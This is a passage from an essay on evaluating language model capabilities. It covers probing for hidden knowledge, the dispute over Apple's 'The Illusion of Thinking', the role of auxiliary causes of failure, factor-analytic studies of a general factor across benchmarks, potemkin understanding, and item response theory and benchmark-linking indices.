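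He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, added a third measure by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell acceptable from unacceptable sentences using only a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. On syntax, the probes scored 97% on average, while prompting the same models scored 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning the models as chatbots raised the prompted scores on grammar considerably but hardly changed the probes' results, as expected if fine-tuning mostly trained the models to express in their answers a distinction already present in their activations.

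A probe can also succeed by exploiting quirks of the dataset. He and colleagues therefore trained the same classifier on random numbers, fixed for each sentence, and lowered the real score according to how well this control did. They still go too far in treating the probe as a ground truth for competence, because it shows only that the information is present in the activations, and a network may carry information that it never uses. Sentence probabilities are better evidence of use because they show that the distinction affects the model's predictions, but they don't establish a capability in the full sense either.

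### Unequal tests

Comparisons between models and people mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on verbs in nested clauses, as in "The dogs that the boy that the teachers like feeds bark", and people did better. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. Lampinen retested the models with a few worked examples in the prompt, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something, but the people had also received training.

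A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If it runs K, T, B, R, G, M, W, P and KTB becomes KTG, then RGM should become RGP. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet.

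Millière and Rathkopf think the counting could explain the gap. It is less clear that counting is incidental to the task, since anyone applying this particular analogy has to find the letter after next. One could ask the models for the letter after next without the analogy. If they fail at that about as often as they fail at the analogies, counting is probably the cause.

A well-known failure of language models is miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare it to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Anyone can test this explanation by typing the word with a space between letters, which usually gives each letter its own token and so should make the counting easier. Whatever the cause, the model is still unreliable for a user who needs letters counted in ordinary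 text.

### Knowledge that a model rarely expresses

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know more facts than they state. Wrong answers to factual questions seem to have fewer explanations other than ignorance, since a model that knows which company made a certain bus only has to name it. The paper measures knowledge of a fact by K, the share of all pairs of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question in which the correct answer scores higher. The scoring method may be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method yields a higher average K than any external one.

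Researchers gave three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The internal method for scoring answers was a probe trained on other questions. The external methods included the probability that the model would generate the answer and the probability that it would call the answer true when shown it.

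One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The correct answers were "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked three of these correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

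Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though it appeared in none of the samples. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the samples would have raised it to 32.0%.

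*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap. In two model families and on every benchmark tried, probes picked the right option more often than the models did. But critics have questioned what such probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes experiments that corrupted parts of a model's internal states. The parts that mattered for true answers also mattered for false answers built on strong associations, which suggests that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises the possibility that a probe relies on features of the question, such as its topic, that any model would pick up. This objection mostly does not apply to the work of Gekhman and colleagues, because they rank answers to the same question.

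They are more vulnerable to a result in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). In the usual setting, where the probe judges answers that a model has generated, a crude baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes. The Volvo question shows how this could happen. A rule that favours answers sharing a word with the question would rank both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones without any knowledge of buses.

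The same paper describes a task without this loophole. An ant walks on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about where it ends up is true, which nobody can do from the statement alone. On short walks, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long walks, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the paper treats this as no hidden knowledge. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not. Some hidden knowledge probably exists, but the 40% is likely to be an overestimate if the probes used such cues.

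A test that needs no probe would be more convincing. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model produce the rest. Because a first token also narrows the options, the test includes as controls wrong first tokens that belong to the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. If the correct first token leads to the correct answer far more often than chance and these controls would predict, the model had stored the fact but had trouble recalling it. The paper also cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that recalling facts, rather than storing them, limits the most advanced models.

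### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about auxiliary factors began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models. They chose four puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

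Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times at each size on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini for accuracy. Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

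Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The comment made three main objections. First, the River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are mathematically impossible, and models scored zero for failing to solve them. Second, long Hanoi solutions risked exceeding the output limit, and one user had seen a model stop and write that it was doing so to avoid making the list too long. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

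The first objection was correct, but the second is weaker than it sounds. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen allows 10 tokens per move. The last column below shows how often a model would produce a perfect list of moves if each move independently had a 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
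| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The list of moves doesn't exceed 64,000 tokens until there are 13 disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around 8. Lawsen had put the limit much lower in a first draft, partly by assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10 disks.

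Small random errors that add up are a better candidate, though a constant error rate does not fit the results in the table. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks. With an error rate that low, it would still have succeeded most of the time with 8, but its accuracy there was close to zero. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with 10. Shojaee and colleagues removed one source of randomness by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, and the collapse came slightly earlier. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) still defends an explanation of this type. It reports a retest with 10 disks in which models had to give only a set number of opening moves, with labels shuffled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, and the paper's formula for accumulating errors fits the curve.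 The formula is more flexible than a constant rate, and a good fit doesn't exclude other causes.

The revised paper drops the impossible cases of River Crossing and points out that models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) retested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only, ten times each. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and much of the supposed collapse on this puzzle came from the choice of cases. However, Apple tested different models, so Gemini's success doesn't show that Claude failed with three pairs for a reason other than inability.

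They also tested the output-limit explanation by asking for a few Hanoi moves at a time and continuing from where the last batch ended. Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks on, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule. Splitting the task into batches did not stop the risk of error from building up, since one illegal move in any batch ended the attempt.

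A similar collapse occurs outside these puzzles. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) finds that advanced models failed at long chains of logical steps without tools, and that letting them write and run code removed much of the problem.

The remaining disagreement is about which ability the puzzles should test. For Lawsen, a model that can write the program understands the puzzle, and asking it to list thousands of moves tests only whether it can type them out. Shojaee and colleagues compare answering with a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that produces one may be reciting it. Both views can be right, because they concern different abilities. The models could supply a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry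 out a few hundred steps of it unaided. Neither fact justifies a general claim that they can or cannot reason.

### When a failure should count

Someone can always blame a model's failure on something other than inability: odd wording if the task was short, a length limit if it was long, or some hidden process if neither applies. Anyone who accepts all such excuses can credit a model with any ability, so saying that a model has an ability no longer means anything.

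*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proposes a standard under which failures do count against a model. The tester names a competence and writes a program that generates problems of any size, all following the same rule. Each problem comes in several versions with the same answer. The model meets the condition for competence only if it correctly answers every version of every problem the program can generate. A limited number of tests can show that a model fails this condition, but cannot show that it meets it.

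In this elementary task, the models read statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order and then answered whether one person was in front of another. In the second version, some statements read "Bob is behind Amy" instead. The lines contained 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each length. The six GPT and Qwen models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand.

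GPT-4.1 did well on short lines. On lines of 1,024 people, it averaged 73.1% over the two versions of each question. It got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs and both wrong in 10.5%. In the other 32.7%, it got one right and one wrong, depending on the wording. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" cut its accuracy across all line lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%. With "left" and "right", it answered yes to 78% of the questions, although yes was correct for only half of them.

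The task is even easier than it looks, because the question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. Each of them appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question. Since the task doesn't require a thousand steps of reasoning, its length doesn't excuse the failures. For the same reason, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, the failures don't show that the models are incapable of long chains of reasoning.

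Auxiliary factors affect even these results. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 got over 99% of both versions right on lines of up to 1,024 people, compared with 77.1% and 82.6% without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, was right in more than 99% of the answers it finished. It scored 87.0% and 79.1% when unfinished answers were counted as wrong, so nearly all of its failures came from running out of tokens. On lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the equivalent one. It was not cut off, so these failures are harder to attribute to auxiliary factors. That test also presented the problems differently, so the longer lines may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

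A model can have a capability without solving every problem in a family, because a capability requires only reliable success. People would make mistakes with 1,024 names too. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people also make systematic errors on simple problems. Many judge it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is, yet psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability. The failures on short lines are stronger evidence of inability, because length doesn't explain them. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answer to both versions in 87% of pairs with four people but only 72.5% with eight. That is good evidence that it can't reliably apply the rule to eight people when it has to answer immediately. Jiang and Zhai themselves warn against going further and concluding that such a model has no useful reasoning ability.

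### Telling an auxiliary cause from a missing ability

A tester can check whether something other than inability caused a failure by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the model then succeeds. If a token limit caused the failure, the model should succeed when the limit is raised. If it still fails, the tester has ruled out one way a capable model could have failed, so the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

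A model that fails a task and then succeeds with help may still lack the ability being tested, because the help alone may explain the success. To check this, the tester should give the same help to a model known to lack the ability and see whether it still fails. Suppose one failure has lowered the probability that a model has the ability to 0.38, as in the calculation at the start, and the model then succeeds with help. A capable model would succeed with this help 90% of the time. The probability rises to about 0.85 if models without the ability succeed with the help only 10% of the time, but only to about 0.41 if they succeed 80% of the time.

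Some of the experiments above contain a check of this sort. The random numbers that He and colleagues gave their classifier contain no grammar, so any success the classifier had with them did not come from the language model. The wrong first tokens in the recall test serve as a similar check. Lampinen's retest would be stronger if it included a model that had never learned the grammar of nested clauses, to see whether a few examples are enough to teach it. Lawsen's program test needs a puzzle with new rules and no published solution, because a model that could not solve the Tower of Hanoi might still have memorised the code.

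The procedure has practical limits. For some abilities, testers have no model that is known to lack the ability but is otherwise similar to the tested one. A much weaker model may fail to use the help at all, which would make the help seem to give away less of the answer than it does. Several causes can also act together. If a model receives "strawberry" as three tokens and must also answer without writing out any steps, spacing out the letters may not be enough, and a tester who tried only that would wrongly conclude that tokenization played no part in the failure.

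## Whether success on some tasks reveals a general ability

The main evidence that a model's success on a few tasks can predict its performance on others comes from comparing many models on many tests. Models that beat the others on one test usually beat them on the rest. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and Spearman attributed it to a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or g. Researchers have since applied his methods to language models.

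### How factor analysis works

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose that many models take tests of mathematics, programming and history, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8:

| | Mathematics | Programming | History |
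|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| History | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Researchers first rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, of 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, called the first component. The weights are equal here, say (1, 1, 1), because the tests are interchangeable. Multiplying each row of the table by these weights and adding up gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the result is the original weights times 2.6. This makes 2.6 an eigenvalue of the table. It equals the variance of the weighted sum once the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of the total variance.

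The other two eigenvalues are 0.2 each. One belongs to the weights (1, −1, 0), which measure how much better a model is at mathematics than at programming. So the models in this example differ much more in overall ability than in their relative strengths.

If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. Its share would be 33% even for three unrelated tests, so the figure means little without the number of tests.

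Factor analysis proper also assumes that a hidden factor produces the correlations. Each score is the factor times a "loading", plus a remainder specific to that test. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so here each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The first component's 87% is higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Published studies use both methods, so a difference of a few percentage points between studies may reflect only the choice of method.

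Most of the researchers below used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generated random data of the same size as the real data, checked how large the eigenvalues got by chance, and kept only the factors whose eigenvalues were larger.

### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these studies, found three factors rather than one. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next token in samples of text). Larger models scored higher on all three. Models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at language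 modelling (r = −0.50), which would be odd if there were only one ability. But 27 tasks are a lot for 29 models, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistical model fitted rather poorly. The three factors also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could still underlie them.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but a statistical model with those four gave no usable solution. The version that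 fitted had only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

A factor this strong supports decent but fallible predictions. The average loading was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average on the general factor is ahead of about 84% of models. It still has about an 8% chance of scoring below average on a test with the average loading, and a 20% chance on the test with the lowest.

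Studies of more recent models also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor had changed over time. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, it accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. On four of those benchmarks, it accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024, which were too few to test for a second factor. A second factor did not pass the test in any larger group.

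The general factor's share of the differences between models fell, while their scores rose. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies began to build reasoning models and to train specifically for programming. This is plausible, but the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven. As models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of those differences, which lowers the correlations even if the models haven't specialised.

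In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether tests that imitate paid work measure something that ordinary benchmarks miss. The data came from a leaderboard in July 2026 and included 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. One model can appear in several configurations with different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis again retained only one factor. Four of the benchmarks were "economic": GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (an agent working at a command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (simulated customer service). These four did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

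A second test gave a different result. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, first using their plain average, a simple kind of capability index, and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but inconclusive for τ²-Bench. This suggests that three of the four economic benchmarks depart somewhat from the single-factor pattern, but the departure is not specific to economic benchmarks, because the three factors also did better on seven of the eight others. The result held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

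### From a general factor to a general ability

These findings tempt people to conclude that a model with high scores has a general ability that will carry over to new tasks. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Across models, scores on different tests correlate positively.
2. A single factor accounts for most of the differences between models.
3. This factor reflects an ability that each model has to some degree and uses on all the tests.
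4. Untested tasks call on the same ability.
5. So a model that scores high on the tests will also do well on untested tasks.

The studies support the first two premises well, but the third doesn't follow from them. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate without all sharing any one ability. For example, suppose three unrelated skills, A, B and C, vary equally between models. The first test measures A + B, the second A + C and the third B + C. Each pair of tests shares one skill out of two, so every correlation is 0.5. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the first component accounts for 67% of the variance, even though no skill contributes to all three tests.

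Someone who only wants predictions may not care whether the old scores reflect one ability or three, since either way they will help to predict performance on a new task that also draws on skills A, B and C. But the scores would not correlate with performance on a task that depends on a fourth, unrelated skill, and the tester could not tell this from the scores alone.

Because the factor describes only how models differ, it can also miss abilities that they share. If every model read English equally well, the analysis would not detect reading ability, however much the tests depended on it. Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models on the five benchmarks. The remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, from which Krakauer infers that models gain in some abilities at the expense of others. However, arithmetic alone would produce that average. The general factor weighted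 the five tests almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on some tests must be below it on others. Five remainders of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. For instance, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59 after the removal.

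Another objection is that the positive manifold could arise simply because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated with general ability at 0.54, with most of the gains below about 10 billion weights. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from every score, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the general factor's share from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu cut the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true drop could be zero. So the trend explains part of the general factor but probably not most of it.

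A general ability can be real even if we can explain where it comes from. If more weights and better training make a model better at everything, it has become generally better. The more important question is why training has such broad effects. It may teach methods that also work on unfamiliar problems, or the training text may simply cover the subjects of all the tests, in which case the model could do badly on anything the text left out. Ilić and Gignac leave this open, saying that the factor may represent achievement, or acquired expertise, rather than intelligence, which requires coping with novelty. Correlations between familiar benchmarks aren't enough to tell which it is.

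Factor analysis also treats every model as independent, though many are closely related. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, 17 came from OpenAI and Cohere, and several were different sizes of the same model. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warns that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting related models as independent makes results look more certain than they are and biases them towards the families with the most models.

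The general factor still appears after researchers correct for this. Ilić and Gignac got much the same results with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose. Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained, and still found a strong general factor that rose reliably with model size. The benchmark names explained only part of the remaining pattern. Even with these corrections, nearly all the models are transformers trained on overlapping text, so the results may not apply to AI systems built differently.

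The fourth premise depends on how well the tests represent other tasks, and benchmarks tend to be alike. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. Developers also train models with well-known benchmarks in mind, which can raise all the scores at once. Zhu's data are partial evidence against this objection. The economic benchmarks include command-line work, which is quite unlike answering exam questions, yet these benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

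Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a puzzle about abstract patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with that average when the models received it as pictures. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a weak correlation is what one would expect if a general factor did not extend to this kind of task. The standard benchmarks alone would not have revealed the weak correlation.

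The evidence is good enough to predict that a new model of a familiar type will probably lead on a benchmark similar to existing ones if it already leads on most of those. The evidence is much weaker for tasks with requirements unlike those of any existing benchmark.

### Why inferences about people can fail for models

People often infer each other's general abilities from success on particular tasks, with some justification. General intelligence in people predicts how well they do at school and at work. People also mostly find the same things hard, so someone who can do a difficult task can usually do easier ones that resemble it. But the tasks that are difficult for models are not always the ones that are difficult for people.

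In one of the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.900 out of 1 on average, and 0.981 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was mostly in remembering those moves. The models always had the record, and several still scored close to zero on the hard version with images. On one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it also received the same information as text. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower in the same conditions as people did.

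*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation of why exams work for people. An exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus, so a single question can expose the mistake.

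Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a "keystone" if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. Anyone who misinterprets the concept in one of the ways people do will get at least one question wrong. A model may misinterpret the concept in a way that no person does, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still apply the concept wrongly elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce the rhyme when completing a poem, and then stated that its own words didn't rhyme.

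To measure how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate on classification to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly better than average at classifying but worse at editing.

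*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a correct definition does not establish understanding in people either, and models are not unusual in defining a concept well but applying it badly. This objection weakens the experiment more than the theory, because an examiner could ask questions that test understanding better than a request for a definition does.

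Some of the errors may have other causes. Tokens carry little direct information about how words sound, which matters for rhyme. Some of the psychology examples were posts from an online forum, where even experts might disagree about whether someone shows a particular bias. To establish that the pattern is inhuman, researchers would need to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. The results do show that, for these models, a good definition was an unreliable sign that the model could apply the concept, so a tester who cares about application should test it directly.

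### GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks

A single model can score very differently on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Yet the same model scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share on which human judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's.

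This profile is compatible with a strong general factor. Factor analysis rescales every test to remove differences in difficulty, so it measures only how models compare with each other. If three models scored 60%, 80% and 97% on a mathematics test and 5%, 12% and 21% on freelance projects, the correlation would be 0.99, even though the best model's two scores are 76 points apart. A general factor lets people predict that a model which leads in mathematics will probably also lead in freelance work, but not that it will do that work well.

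An agent that does well on mathematics problems but poorly on freelance projects may lack abilities that only the projects require, such as judging whether a drawing looks right or working out what a client wants from a vague description. People's abilities can be uneven too, and few research mathematicians could do an animator's job. Alternatively, the agent may have lacked software that a professional would use, or testers may have elicited its abilities poorly, for example with a scaffold that let it submit work without checking it. Testers could separate these explanations by changing the software, the prompts and the token budget one at a time. If none of these changes affects the score much, a lack of ability becomes more likely.

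In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, so Astra must have failed on many projects that an AI agent can complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, which suggests that the gap reflects a real difference between the models rather than Anthropic getting more out of its own model than out of a competitor's. The effort setting could still account for part of the gap, since it is itself a form of elicitation.

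The scoring rule probably widens the gap too, because one serious flaw can make a whole project fail. If a project had 15 independent requirements and a model had a 90% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time (0.9^15). Raising that chance to 94% would nearly double its success rate, to 40%. A model could therefore be good at almost every part of the work and still fail most projects. Hard mathematics also takes many correct steps, but a model can often check those as it goes, whereas it may not notice that a finished design looks wrong.

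The published scores don't show how much each of these causes contributed. The 76-point difference also doesn't measure how much better Astra is at mathematics than at freelance work, since scoring 21% on one test may take more ability than scoring 97.6% on another.

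## Measuring capability on a common scale

To compare results on tests of unequal difficulty, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on mathematics and on freelance projects, evaluators need a single scale that measures both task difficulty and model ability.

### Item response theory

Psychologists often build such scales with item response theory. An item is a single question, and the probability that a model answers it correctly is

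P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty, and c is the probability of guessing correctly.

Take a question with four options, so that c = 0.25, and let a = 1.5 and b = 1. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Ability θ | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
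|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 26% | 39% | 62.5% | 86% | 99.8% | 99.998% |

A very weak model does little better on the item than guessing. When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, its probability of answering correctly is halfway between the guessing rate and 1. The item separates models well when their abilities are near its difficulty, but it barely distinguishes a model with ability 5 from one with ability 8, because both are far from that difficulty.

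Evaluators know almost none of these numbers in advance, so they give many items to many models and use software to search for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Two models that each get 70% right can receive very different ability estimates if one of them answered harder items.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses ability estimates of this kind to track the price of AI services, notes the same about its own scale. A model at 140 is therefore not twice as able as one at 70.

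### Joining benchmarks into one index

Few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, handles this by treating each benchmark much like a single large item, with its own difficulty and slope. The resulting capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

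The method can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 50% on a hard one, and a third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. With a = 1 and no guessing, a score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The third model is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark, because 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)) = 0.90, and 1.4 units below the hard one. The new model is therefore 3.6 units above the old one and should score about 97% on the easy benchmark.

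In this example, the comparison between the other two models depends entirely on the third. If the third model's training data had included answers to the easy benchmark, the estimated gap between the other two would be too wide. A real index has many such linking models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

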